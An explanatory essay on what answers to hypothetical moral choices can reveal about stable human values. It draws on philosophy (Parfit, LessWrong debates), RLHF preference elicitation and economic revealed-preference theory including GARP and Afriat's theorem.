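# Inferring stable human values from answers to hypothetical choices

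## What an answer to a hypothetical choice could show

When someone asks Anna "Would you die to save ten strangers?" and she says yes, she makes a hypothetical choice. She answers a question of the form "what would you choose if ...?", and her answer has no consequences. Economists, psychologists and philosophers ask such questions to learn what people value, often because the real choice would be too rare or too cruel to arrange. Anna's answer is an extreme hypothetical choice, which is one with stakes such as death, torture or the fate of many people. Probably nobody will ever be able to compare her answer with what she does.

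Anna's yes could have at least five explanations, and whether it shows that she puts the lives of ten strangers above her own depends on which one is right.

### Five readings of one answer

Anna's yes may express a stable value, meaning a ranking she keeps across times, moods and wordings as long as she believes the same facts. If so, she would also say yes next month or with a headache, and she would say no to the reversed question, "Would you let ten strangers die in order to live?" She could still change her answer without changing her values if she learned that the ten had a fatal illness and would die within the week anyway.

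Or Anna may have a present preference that will pass. A present preference is what a person ranks higher when answering, in their current state and setting. Perhaps Anna has just seen a film about a wartime rescue. Her yes is sincere and correctly describes how she feels that evening, but the feeling is gone by morning.

Anna may also be wrong about what she would do. Psyche's *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* points out that most people trust themselves to predict how they would act when morals are at stake. Anna pictures herself stepping forward, but she might freeze when the time comes. Someone who modestly says no might also be wrong, and jump into the river without thinking.

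Anna may also lean towards the answer her friends would like to hear, even if she isn't lying, because saying yes sounds better than saying no. A researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* suggested that hypothetical judgments leave people free to pick the most socially acceptable option, because they do not have to live with the result.

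Finally, Anna may have had no view until the question came up. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic argue in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values* (2006) that people cannot know in advance what they want in every possible situation, so they have to build specific preferences from more basic values, and they look for cues while doing so. People may have no ranking at all for some options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who cannot say whether she prefers the death of two particular acquaintances or the death of one particular friend. If an interviewer insists on an answer, the person will give one, but we could hardly say that the interviewer has discovered a preference she already had.

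An answer made up on the spot can still be evidence of a person's values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which is about people who rate chatbots' replies, distinguishes two cases. Some people have no attitude and answer only because the task requires it, so their answers give no evidence of their values. Others form a judgment from considerations they do care about, and which consideration decides the answer depends on what the question brings to mind. If Anna says yes because of a lasting concern for other people, her answer is weak evidence of that concern, even though she might have said no to a different wording.

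These readings overlap. Anna could have the stable value, want to impress her friends and be wrong about her nerve, all at once. That makes her yes hard to interpret. Suppose, using invented figures, that one person in five has the stable value, and that nine in ten of those people say yes, as do six in ten of everybody else. Out of 100 people, 18 say yes and have the value, while 48 say yes and lack it. An observer who hears a yes should then raise the probability of the value from 20% to 18/66, or about 27%. A no would be more informative, because only 2 of the 34 people who say no have the value, or about 6%. A yes is weak evidence here mainly because six in ten people without the value also say yes, and it would be weaker still if that share were higher.

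Ghafouri and colleagues list four marks of a genuine preference: the person gives the same response at different times, gives it under equivalent wordings, chooses accordingly when a real choice comes, and holds related attitudes that fit. An interviewer can check three of these with Anna, but can almost never compare her answer about an extreme case with a real choice. Consistent answers can also hide a misunderstanding. Anna may have pictured ten children and a painless death, while the interviewer had in mind ten adults and a fire. She could then give the same answer every year for the rest of her life without the interviewer learning what she would choose in the case he meant.

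### Would I, should I, and what do I want now?

People who answer "Would you die to save ten strangers?" may be answering any of three different questions.

The answer to "Would I?" is a prediction. Whether it is true depends on what Anna would actually do, and she has no special authority over that; her sister might predict it better. The answer to "Should I?" is a judgment about which act is right or best, and a person can endorse an act that they are sure they would never perform. Laibson (2010), in lecture slides on economic welfare, says that what I do and what I should do are potentially different, though they have some connection. The answer to "What do I want now about what I do then?" is a present preference about Anna's own later conduct.

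The wanting question is the least familiar. Suppose a man imagines needing a heart transplant in old age, when the money could do far more good for others. He expects that he would accept the transplant because he would be afraid of dying, but he thinks he should decline. He also now wants to decline, so he would press a button today that bound him to do so. Such a button would be a commitment device, an arrangement by which a person limits or penalises their own later choices.

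Other combinations are just as coherent. A father of small children may know that he would jump in after a drowning stranger, believe that he owes it to his children to stay on the bank, and hope that he manages to stay there. A woman may accept that dying for the ten would be right, expect to run away, and have no wish to be bound in advance, so she would not press the button. A yes to one question therefore does not settle the others.

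The technical term "preference" is ambiguous in the same way. In decision theory, a preference is only an ordering of two options. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that theorists variously interpret this ordering as a disposition to choose one option, as liking it more, or as an all-things-considered judgment in its favour. The disposition bears on "would I?", while the judgment comes close to "should I?". An interviewer who records Anna's yes as "prefers dying to letting ten strangers die" has not found out which question she answered.

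If the man in the transplant example ranks declining higher today and accepting higher in the hospital, while believing the same facts, then he has two present preferences, and neither ranking is stable. The definition of a stable value doesn't settle whether his calm answer shows what he really values, or whether a value that gives way whenever it requires sacrifice was never much of a value.

### The basic terms

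To choose is to take one option when others are available, as when Anna orders tea in a café that also serves coffee. A preference is a ranking in her mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it as a subjective comparative evaluation, subjective because it belongs to someone and comparative because it sets one thing against another.

 Anna can prefer tea to coffee on a train that serves neither.

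A value is something a person cares about beyond the options of the moment, and it can explain many preferences. For example, Anna cares about keeping her word, so she would rather sit through a dull dinner she promised to attend than stay at home. According to *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), values are appealing because they are supposed to be what people really care about, whereas preferences depend on a current understanding of the options. What Anna cares about shows in how she ranks things, and a stable value is a lasting ranking of this kind.

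Economists use the term "revealed preference" for a ranking that an observer infers from what someone chose among the available options. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) give the example of a ten-year-old who picks chocolate ice cream over vanilla, and they see no reason to doubt that she likes chocolate better. They are more careful about a worker who puts all her retirement savings into her employer's stock, because her choice probably reveals some confusion about risk along with her tastes.

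What a choice shows about a person's values also depends on what else was available. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, imagines Janet, who takes a job at a company called Soulcrushingjobs.com because otherwise her children will not eat. Edelman argues that if she was desperately looking for anything that paid, her choice is evidence about her situation more than about her values, and that she would prefer a better situation.

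A stated preference is a ranking that an observer infers from what someone says. If Anna tells a colleague that she would rather take the stairs than the lift, but takes the lift every morning, her stated preference is for the stairs and her revealed preference is for the lift. Her "yes" about the ten strangers can supply only a stated preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret such answers. One can treat them as introspective reports, which are as reliable as Anna's access to her own mind, or as verbal behaviour, on a par with any other behaviour. On the second interpretation, Anna chose between saying "yes" and saying "no" at a dinner table, and neither option involved dying.

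An altruistic value is caring about what happens to others for its own sake, and a self-interested value is caring about what happens to oneself, including one's reputation and feelings. Anna acts altruistically when she feeds her neighbour's cat because she does not want it to go hungry. Self-interested acts can look much the same to an observer. The 2010 blog post *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on gifts he made to support a resource he benefited from. The post uses "selfish" to describe what people do for themselves, without blame, and "self-interested" is equally neutral here.

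A learner is a person or program that infers values from choices or answers, such as a waiter who starts bringing Anna tea before she orders. A value is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would distinguish it from the alternatives. Suppose Anna always orders black tea, and the waiter wonders whether she likes the taste or avoids milk. If every other drink in the café contains milk, he can't find out by watching her order more times, but he might if the café added black coffee to the menu.

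Beshears and colleagues describe a more serious case of the same problem. The members of a household that saves little may care much less about later years than about the present and have correctly predicted their health care costs, or they may care a good deal about later years and have underestimated those costs. An observer therefore cannot tell from the low savings rate how much they care about the future without also knowing what they expect.

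### Why the problem arises in AI alignment

AI alignment is the project of getting AI systems to act reliably according to people's values. Developers cannot load these values into a system directly, so they need some rule for inferring them from people's choices and answers.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a widely used method of this sort. Annotators compare pairs of replies from a language model and mark the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their marks, and the developers then adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its replies highly. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this assumes each annotator has a preference, the task captures it, and pooling the marks of people who disagree recovers the true signal. All five readings of Anna's yes also apply to an annotator's mark, though the stakes are lower. Other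 methods, such as inverse reinforcement learning, use behaviour to infer the reward that an agent pursues, given a model of how it chooses. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) directly compares the two sources for AI agents that can learn what a person wants from either written prompts or the person's choices.

Suppose that Anna gives an AI assistant access to her bank account. She once told it that she would give away everything she did not need, but each month she spends what is left over on travel. How much the assistant should donate depends on the goal its designer had in mind. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), distinguishes several such goals, and *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) restates them in the first person. An assistant that does "what I instruct it to do" donates nothing, since Anna gave no instruction.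 One that does "what my behaviour reveals I prefer" spends the money on travel. One that does what she would want if she were rational and informed has to infer this from her remark and her spending.

In practice, developers have relied heavily on preferences, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that this is not enough, partly because what people click on may not reflect their values. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 highly cited papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for them. These figures probably overstate how common this is across the field, because the team collected papers that cite four well-known works on learning from human feedback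 and on training assistants, and such papers could be expected to focus on preferences. The sample also stops in 2024. Still, researchers in that influential line of work mostly don't examine the step from preference to value.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that preferences are the wrong target. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that a ranking leaves out those reasons, so it is a poor guide to what a person would endorse when the options are new. They would align AI systems with normative standards suited to each system's role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. Accepting this would change what Anna's yes has to be evidence for, but it would not make the inference any easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the more ambitious systems will still have to learn how each person's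 preferences arise from underlying values. A learner can infer very little about that from a yes, and would do better to ask Anna why she said it.

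## Thought experiments about people whose values change

The example of a man who would press a button today to stop himself accepting a heart transplant in old age comes from an argument on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. In August 2010 a member called multifoliaterose posted *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity*. He objected to forum members promoting cryonics as a way of helping others. Cryonics means freezing people when they die in the hope of reviving them later. A reader pointed out that a heart transplant costs about as much as cryonics, and asked whether getting one was selfish too. multifoliaterose replied that if he were too debilitated to contribute anything of comparable value, he would rather decline the transplant and have the money go to an effective charity.

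Imagined cases like this one can test general claims. One coherent case of a person who chooses against their values is enough to cast doubt on the claim that what people choose is by definition what they value, though it doesn't show how many such people there are. Multifoliaterose's report of what he would do is also an answer to a hypothetical choice, so it is open to the same doubts as Anna's yes.

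### The transplant and the torture

One commenter believed that multifoliaterose was sincere and even shared his resolve, but suspected that "I would find reasons to conclude otherwise were I actually in that situation." multifoliaterose similarly admitted that he might very well take the transplant when the time came. He had meant to say what he should do, and he would still press the button now.

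He added a second case. Suppose that during a year of torture, his captors offer to stop for a while in exchange for 50 more years of torture later. He might accept while in pain, but he would bind himself in advance to refuse.

He explained these cases in two ways that do not fit together well. He said that a person's values vary with time, and that his own true values would be very different under torture. He also said that his answers in a neutral state represent his true values better than his answers in distress would. If the first explanation is right, the patient who accepts the heart is acting on his true values at that time, and the button lets his earlier self overrule his later one. If the second is right, the patient has lost sight of values he still holds, and the button protects them. A calm answer is evidence of a stable value only if the second explanation is right. He trusted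 his calm judgement because he valued coherence and found his immediate reactions incoherent, but a coherent set of judgements can still be wrong about what he cares about.

A critic in the same discussion thought multifoliaterose was mistaken about his own values, because evolution gave human beings drives such as self-preservation that make them care more about themselves than about strangers. The critic thought the button proved nothing, since a man with mistaken beliefs about his values would use it to act on those beliefs. Asked how many times more a person values himself than a random stranger, the critic guessed tens or thousands, with a tentative lower bound of ten, and admitted to being as ignorant as anybody. If Anna values her own life as much as ten strangers' lives, dying to save ten strangers is break-even for her, but if she values it as much as a thousand, she is mistaken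 about her values when she says yes.

The critic is right about the button, because pressing it would show what multifoliaterose wants now and how strongly, but not that he has understood himself correctly. The claim about evolution is weaker. It makes it unlikely that anyone values himself and a stranger exactly equally, but it doesn't supply a number. An average for the species also doesn't establish what multifoliaterose himself values, and another commenter objected that human preferences vary enormously.

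The commenter who shared his resolve raised a different objection, based on the economist Robin Hanson's distinction between "near" thinking, which is concrete and about what is close at hand, and "far" thinking, which is abstract and about what is distant. The commenter had some sympathy for putting far values first, but said that they have a strong element of signalling and biases of their own. When multifoliaterose asked for an example, the answer was a willingness to wreck people's lives for values that may not be well thought out. Katja Grace, quoted in *Cryonics is Very Far* by someone who disagrees with her, explains that if Hanson is right, being ethical about things that will not affect you is safe and still signals good character to others. She nevertheless thinks that such a desire is "not obviously less real" than a selfish one about something near, as long as the person acts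 on it. multifoliaterose has not had the chance to act on his, because the button does not exist. People do sometimes make binding commitments, for instance about savings or smoking, but the stakes are much smaller.

People can also learn something about themselves from fear. In a comment on *Optimism versus cryonics*, a reader describes narrowly escaping a serious injury and being helplessly afraid. The reader concluded, "I had vastly underestimated how much I cared about my own physical safety," and still accepted this when writing, after the danger had passed. A rule that always preferred calm answers to frightened ones would have discarded this evidence. But this is only one person's report, written on the day it happened, and the lesson may have faded within the week.

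The torture case gives little support to the transplant case, even though it looks more convincing. A man who accepts 50 years of torture in exchange for a short rest has chosen badly by his own self-interested values, and he will probably think so as soon as the rest is over. His calm self and his tortured self both want less torture, and the calm one is better at working out how to get it. But the transplant patient gets the extra years of life he wants, and if he recovers, he may never regret his choice. His calm self and his frightened self disagree about how much his life matters compared with other people's, and better reasoning about how to reach a shared goal will not settle that disagreement.

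### Parfit's Russian

Fear and pain complicate both of those cases. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), the philosopher Derek Parfit describes a change of values that involves neither. A young Russian in the nineteenth century expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. Years later, his ideals have faded. He asks her to consent to revoking the document, and says he releases her from her promise.

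Normally the person who received a promise can cancel it, but Parfit makes an exception when something impairs that person's judgement. Anna might promise a friend never to give him cigarettes, and she need not give in when he begs, because addiction has affected his thinking. Extreme pain and extraordinary temptation can also impair judgement. Odysseus, for example, had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The exception covers the torture case but not the Russian's, because Parfit supposes that the Russian's wife has no doubts about her husband's ability to make a considered judgement.

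Parfit's explanation of why she might still refuse begins with what makes someone the same person over time. On what he calls the Complex View, it is bodily and psychological continuity. The psychological part depends on direct connections, such as remembering an experience, carrying out an earlier intention or keeping a character trait. These connections can be stronger or weaker. Where they are weak, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, much as historians divide the history of one country into Anglo-Saxon and medieval England. The wife made her promise to the young socialist, so only he could release her from it, and the man asking now is a later self. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes this way of thinking more plausible, since it does not strictly follow from the view.

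Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's account of promising for the sake of argument and says that Parfit applies only half of it. If one self cannot release people from promises they made to another self, then it also cannot commit another self. But the young man tries to do that when he signs away land that his later self will inherit. A defender of Parfit could reply that giving something away is different from making a promise, and that anyone who spends their savings at twenty also leaves their later self poorer. That reply is weaker here because the young man does not yet own the land.

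Beck also points out that the wife has aged. Suppose twenty years have passed. If that is long enough to turn the husband into a new self, it may have done the same to her, and then she is not the person who made the promise. If neither of them has changed so completely, the husband still has many of his old memories, traits and projects, and his wife married the whole man, not only the socialist in him. He would then keep some of his right to release her, just as she keeps some of her obligation, and Beck thinks it is unclear whether the two cancel out.

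These objections raise problems for the promise, but they don't affect the change of ideals. The Russian sincerely ranked giving the land away above keeping it, and now he sincerely ranks keeping it higher. If nothing he learned in between explains the change, neither ranking is a stable value over his whole life, although each may have lasted for years. Any description of his values therefore has to specify the period it covers.

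The story invites sympathy for the young man, and Parfit's later wording adds to it. In his 1984 book, which Beck quotes, the husband asks his wife to see the older man as his "corrupted later self". In 1973 Parfit had written only "later self". The older man could just as well call the younger one naive. Suppose instead that a young landowner fears he will become a socialist and makes his wife promise to stop him giving the estate away. The story is otherwise the same. A reader who wants the first wife to hold firm and the second to give in is probably judging the ideals, and has learned little about which of a man's rankings is really his.

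In other cases, hardly anyone would favour the earlier self. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew discusses people who are fairly indifferent to raising a child and become devoted to it once the child arrives. Their earlier judgement was calm, but few people would say that their devotion corrupts what they really value. Pettigrew suggests that someone deciding whether to adopt should think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves. The present self decides for them all and owes the future selves some consideration, because they will live with the result. It may also owe something to past selves who made sacrifices.

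Suppose a man now scores staying childless at 6 and adopting at 4. If he does not adopt, he will still score childlessness at 6, but if he adopts, he will come to score being a parent at 9. Let w be the weight the decision gives to his present values, and 1 − w the weight it gives to his later ones. Staying childless is then worth 6 whatever w is, and adopting is worth 4w + 9(1 − w), or 9 − 5w. Adopting is worth more if w is below 0.6. Even if we knew exactly what the man values now and what he would value later, and could compare the two on one scale, we could not work out w from that. Pettigrew says his approach allows a wide range of weights. It would still count against the young Russian, who gives his older self no say.

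### One unit for me or two for my copy

The Russian's ideals change, but LessWrong contributor Wei Dai describes a person whose ranking reverses even though she cares only about her own pleasure throughout. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai asks how an agent could be selfish at all, and takes possible answers from the design of artificial agents. One kind of agent cares only about what it perceives. A second has a detailed description of itself built in from the start, and cares about whatever fits that description. A third begins by caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

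An example from the comments shows the problem with the first design. Suppose a machine is about to copy Anna, who is an egoist. After the copying, one of the two Annas will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two units for the other. Beforehand, Anna thinks of both copies as her future. If she gives each an equal chance of being "her", the first option is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½ to her, and the second is worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1. So she hopes the chooser will pick the two units for the other copy. But after the copying, the chooser feels only her own pleasure, so she takes the one unit rather than nothing.

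The chooser has learned which copy she is, but Anna knew all along that the chooser would learn this. She reverses because "me" referred to two people before the copying and refers to one afterwards. Before stepping into the machine, Anna would therefore want to change herself so that she will choose the two units.

If she managed this, an observer would later see one woman give up a unit of pleasure so that another could have two, and would probably take it for altruism, although the arrangement began as self-interest. Something similar can happen without a copying machine. Two flatmates toss a coin for the larger bedroom, having agreed that the winner will pay more of the rent. A visitor who has not heard about the agreement may think the winner is being generous. A wish to bind oneself to help others is therefore not enough to show an altruistic value. multifoliaterose's button is harder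 to explain this way, because the strangers who would benefit from his refusal are not his possible future selves.

Dai then asks what someone should do on discovering that their values have been shifting like this. An artificial agent of the third design would freeze its values by turning itself into an agent of the second design, with a fixed copy of whatever it cares about at that moment. A human might decide that the shifting was a mistake and return to the values they had before. Someone who returned to the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish, because on this account they started out caring about everyone. A person might also keep their inconsistent way of choosing because they would not like to become too alien. Dai does not know which is right.

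Freezing favours the values a person holds when he first gets the chance to freeze them. While healthy and calm, multifoliaterose would freeze his wish to decline the transplant, but in hospital he might freeze his wish to live. Rewinding avoids that problem, but it leads to altruism only because Dai, to make the example concrete, chose an agent that begins by caring about everyone. One commenter gave a different account of infancy, in which a child first forms the idea of a person and then learns concern for itself and concern for others at different rates. If that is right, the child never cared about everyone, so rewinding would not return it to that state.

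Another commenter wondered whether people's values are selfish. People might care about everyone's experiences but unconsciously assume that other people's experiences are less real than their own. Such a person would behave much like an egoist, so an observer would need to know the person's beliefs to tell the difference. The commenter expected that even evidence from neuroscience would not settle the question, because deciding which findings support which answer is partly a moral judgement.

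### Altruism under pressure

In all of these cases, the calm, generous declaration is taken to be sincere. Jessica Taylor, who has worked in AI alignment research, doubts that it usually expresses what the speaker wants. Alice's nerves run to her own stomach and not to Bob's, she argues, so it would be strange if Alice's brain cared about Bob's digestion as much as her own. Evolution also gives reason to expect some selfishness. She concludes that some of what each person wants for its own sake must be selfish, and that people who profess purely altruistic values have usually subtracted the selfish part. Taylor thinks social pressure explains much of this subtraction, which she calls "preference falsification": reporting preferences one does not have because of what others will think or do. Her extreme example is the hero of George Orwell's *1984*, who declares that he loves Big Brother after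 being imprisoned and tortured.

She also describes how this could spread through a group. If everyone says they only want the common good, and the common good is roughly an average of what everyone says they want, then "the common good" refers mostly to itself. Three friends have the same problem if each insists on eating wherever the others want.

The discussion where multifoliaterose made his declaration shows signs of pressure. One reader was offended at being implicitly shut out of the community for not being a utilitarian, someone who thinks we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Multifoliaterose added disclaimers to *Against Cryonics & For Cost-Effective Charity*, denying that he was pressing anyone to sacrifice themselves and saying he did not think Americans should sacrifice their well-being for others. So at least some readers felt pushed towards altruism. It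 is harder to tell whether he felt pushed himself, since he was also arguing with a critic who told him to be more selfish.

Social pressure to say yes can make a yes useless as evidence of a value, but it does not make that answer evidence against the value. In the invented population, one person in five would put ten strangers' lives above their own, and nine in ten of those people say yes. If social pressure leads nine in ten of the others to say yes too, then out of 100 people, 18 say yes and have the value, and 72 say yes without having it. The probability that someone who says yes has the value is 18/90, or 20%, the same as before anyone was asked. Taylor's argument therefore does not justify concluding that Anna is probably selfish.

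Taylor's argument is also aimed at pure altruism, which Anna's yes does not require. She could love her life, be terrified of dying and still rank the ten strangers higher. The pressure also doesn't always favour kindness. Taylor mentions people who try to look bad, and someone in a group that admires toughness might hide how much they care.

In the transplant discussion, a commenter pointed out that some people have consciously given up their lives to offer a stranger a chance of survival. The critic who thought multifoliaterose was mistaken about his values put this down to error as well: "Error of judgment. People are crazy." Others asked how the critic could know these people's preferences better than they did, and what values are supposed to be if they do not influence behaviour. The critic answered that a person's values are what would remain after they had resolved all the conflicts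 between their drives, and assumed that the order in which they considered the arguments would make little difference. One of the others doubted this, because accepting one moral argument changes how a person judges the next. The critic called the whole idea confused and speculative, and it comes close to making the claim about selfishness impossible to refute, since any sacrifice can be counted as a mistake.

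Taylor's position accounts better for real sacrifices, because she says only that pure altruism is unusual. Social pressure can also lead people to make sacrifices. In a discussion with a reader, she mentioned the suicides in Germany at the end of the Second World War as a possible case of people acting for a group's purposes at their own expense. The reader replied that many of them may have feared what the victors would do to them. Dying for a cause therefore does not by itself show that someone cared about those who would benefit. If a woman pulls a stranger from a river at night when nobody else is around, she is much less likely to be acting for an audience. Experiments on unobserved giving apply the same idea to small sums of money.

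People seem to say they care about strangers more often than they make career-long sacrifices for them. In *All of multifoliaterose's Comments + Replies*, the blogger Scott Alexander says he knows no one who chose a substantially less enjoyable career in order to help others efficiently. He asks whether multifoliaterose knows anyone who tried and quit, and multifoliaterose does not. If many people were acting on such values, one of the two would probably have met someone who had at least tried. But this is only what two people remembered about their acquaintances, and someone can care a great deal about strangers without choosing a job they enjoy less.

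Even a real sacrifice can be hard to interpret. A commenter on the cryonics post invented a man called Tom, who cares about other people's welfare as much as his own. Because of biases that he could overcome but never has, he consistently acts as if his own welfare mattered 1,000 times as much. Then, in a moment when the biases do not affect him, he gives his life to save 900 people. Someone who truly valued himself as much as 1,000 strangers would not have done that. We know that the sacrifice, rather than his everyday conduct, expressed Tom's values only because the commenter says so. A neighbour who had watched Tom for years could conclude instead that he always cared mostly about himself and got carried away one afternoon. Both explanations fit everything Tom did. The transplant case and the Russian's do not specify the person's true values. They show that what a person endorses now can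 differ from what he later chooses, but not which of the two is the value.

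## What revealed-preference theory can prove from choices

Tom's neighbour could watch him for years and still have two explanations that fit everything he did. Economists have worked out what such observation can and cannot prove, starting with grocery purchases.

In the 1930s economists explained purchases by supposing that each person ranks all the bundles of goods they might buy. A utility function represents such a ranking by giving higher numbers to higher-ranked bundles. Nobody could measure utility, and the economist Paul Samuelson wanted to do without it. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts his attempt and the work that followed. (This is not the Beck who criticised Parfit's Russian.) In 1938 Samuelson tried to derive the economists' predictions from restrictions on choices alone, and partly succeeded. In 1950 Houthakker supplied what was missing, and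 in 1967 Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases, so the work led to a way of calculating the utility that Samuelson had wanted to do without.

### Two shopping trips

Suppose Anna buys only tea and coffee. In the first week, a packet of tea costs 1 and a packet of coffee costs 2, so the prices are (1,2). She buys two packets of tea and four of coffee, written (2,4), for 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10. She could have bought (4,2) instead for 4 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 8.

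Economists say that (2,4) is "revealed preferred" to (4,2) because Anna bought the first when the second cost no more. Here the preference is strict, because (4,2) cost 2 less. She could have bought (4,2) and used the 2 left over to buy a little more of both goods. If she likes having more, she must therefore rank (2,4) above (4,2), not level with it.

In the second week the prices are (2,1). Anna buys (4,2), which again costs 10, although (2,4) would have cost 8. So (4,2) is strictly revealed preferred to (2,4), which contradicts her choice in the first week. This violates Samuelson's weak axiom, under which someone who reveals a preference for one bundle over another must never reveal the opposite preference.

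If Anna had bought (6,2) in the first week and (2,6) in the second, her choices would not contradict each other. Each week, the bundle she bought would have cost 10 and the other 14, so she would never have turned down either bundle for the other.

Anna may have had sensible reasons for the first pair of purchases. In both weeks she bought more of whichever good had the higher price, so perhaps she takes a high price as a sign of quality. She may also have gone off coffee or had a guest who drinks tea. The contradiction shows only that no single ranking of these bundles explains both purchases if she prefers more to less.

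The weak axiom compares purchases two at a time, and so it can miss a contradiction that runs through three. Suppose Anna also buys cocoa and spends 5 a week:

| Week | Prices | Anna buys | Cost of (1,2,0) | Cost of (0,1,2) | Cost of (2,0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3,1,1) | (1,2,0) | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | (1,3,1) | (0,1,2) | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | (1,1,3) | (2,0,1) | 3 | 7 | 5 |

She reveals a preference for the first bundle over the second, for the second over the third, and for the third over the first. No two of these purchases contradict each other, but together they form a circle, which no ranking can contain. The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, rules out circles of any length. As stated in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024), it forbids any chain of purchases in which each is revealed preferred to the next and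 the last is strictly revealed preferred to the first. The difference between the two axioms matters in practice because, as *The Theory of Weak Revealed Preference* (Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano, 2019) shows, the standard methods for recovering shoppers' preferences may not be informative enough when shoppers satisfy the weak axiom without maximising any utility function.

### What Afriat proved

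If a person's purchases maximise a utility function that rises with every good, they satisfy GARP, because a violation would require some bundle to score higher than itself. Afriat proved the converse, that if a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, some utility function scores each purchase at least as high as anything else the person could have afforded. The function can be chosen to be continuous, strictly increasing and concave. Concavity means that a mixture of two bundles never scores less than the same mixture of their scores.

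To find such a function, one looks for a score u for each purchase and a positive number λ for each purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ × (what bundle s would have cost at t's prices − what bundle t cost).

In Anna's consistent case, the difference in cost is 14 − 10 = 4 both ways. If both λs are 1, either score can exceed the other by up to 4. In the contradictory case, the difference is 8 − 10 = −2 both ways. Each score would have to be lower than the other, so there is no solution.

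The consistent case has many solutions. Both bundles could score 0, in which case one utility function that explains the purchases is the smaller of (tea + 2 × coffee − 10) and (2 × tea + coffee − 10). But (6,2) could also score 0 and (2,6) score 3, or the other way round. Anna has passed the test, but an observer still doesn't know which bundle she likes better, because she never had the chance to choose between them.

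The theorem does not show that Anna maximises anything. She could satisfy GARP by shopping out of habit or copying her sister's list. The theorem also assumes that people are never completely satisfied, so that some slightly different bundle would always be better. Dziewulski and colleagues point out that without such an assumption no purchases could ever fail the test, since a person who is indifferent between all bundles might buy anything. Assuming that the utility function is concave and continuous adds nothing that an observer could test, because any list of purchases that fits a never-satisfied person's ranking also fits a utility function with both properties.

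### Why one answer can never fail

A single purchase always satisfies GARP, because a violation would require the bundle to cost less than itself. Anna's one answer, that she would die for ten strangers, can't violate it either. Her answer fits a utility function on which the strangers' lives are worth slightly more to her than her own, one on which they are worth a million times more, and one on which she cares only about how people will remember her. GARP can't distinguish between these functions here because it tests whether choices are consistent with each other, and Anna has given only one answer.

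Linked answers are different. Consider three outcomes:

- A: Anna dies and all ten strangers live.
- B: Anna is unharmed and all ten die.
- C: Anna goes blind, six of the strangers live and four die.

Suppose she would choose A over B because she could not live with having let ten people die, B over C because losing her sight seems too much for a partial rescue, and C over A because being blind is better than being dead. Each answer sounds reasonable, and an interviewer who asked only one of the questions would have no reason to doubt her. But if all three preferences are strict, no ranking of A, B and C is consistent with them.

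Even this contradiction doesn't prove that Anna lacked a consistent ranking at any one time, because her ranking may have changed between answers. If she chose A over B on the evening she saw the film about a wartime rescue and answered the other questions a month later, she may have had a different consistent ranking each time. Parfit's Russian could pass the test as a young socialist and again as an older landowner, and fail it only when an economist pooled the two sets of choices. Passing the test doesn't show that a value is stable either, because someone in a temporary mood could answer forty questions in one sitting without a contradiction.

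### Putting prices on survey answers

Economists have applied GARP to how people divide money with others, and researchers have run related tests on moral dilemmas. Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, extends the approach to ordinary opinion surveys. Seror argues that a single unconstrained answer, such as marking 8 out of 10 for agreement, reveals little because the respondent gives up nothing by choosing it. The Priced Survey Methodology therefore asks the same questions many times under different constraints. In each round, every question has a "price", and the total cost of the respondent's answers must equal a fixed budget.

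Suppose a respondent has freely answered 8 to one question and 6 to another. In a later round, both prices might be 1 and the budget 10, so her answers must add up to 10 and she can't repeat 8 and 6. If she picks 7 and 3, she gives up one point on the first question and three on the second, which suggests that the first matters more to her. In other rounds, the price on one or both questions applies to each point by which her answer falls short of 10. These rounds are needed because her ideal answer could lie anywhere on the scale, and constraints from one side would show only one kind of trade-off.

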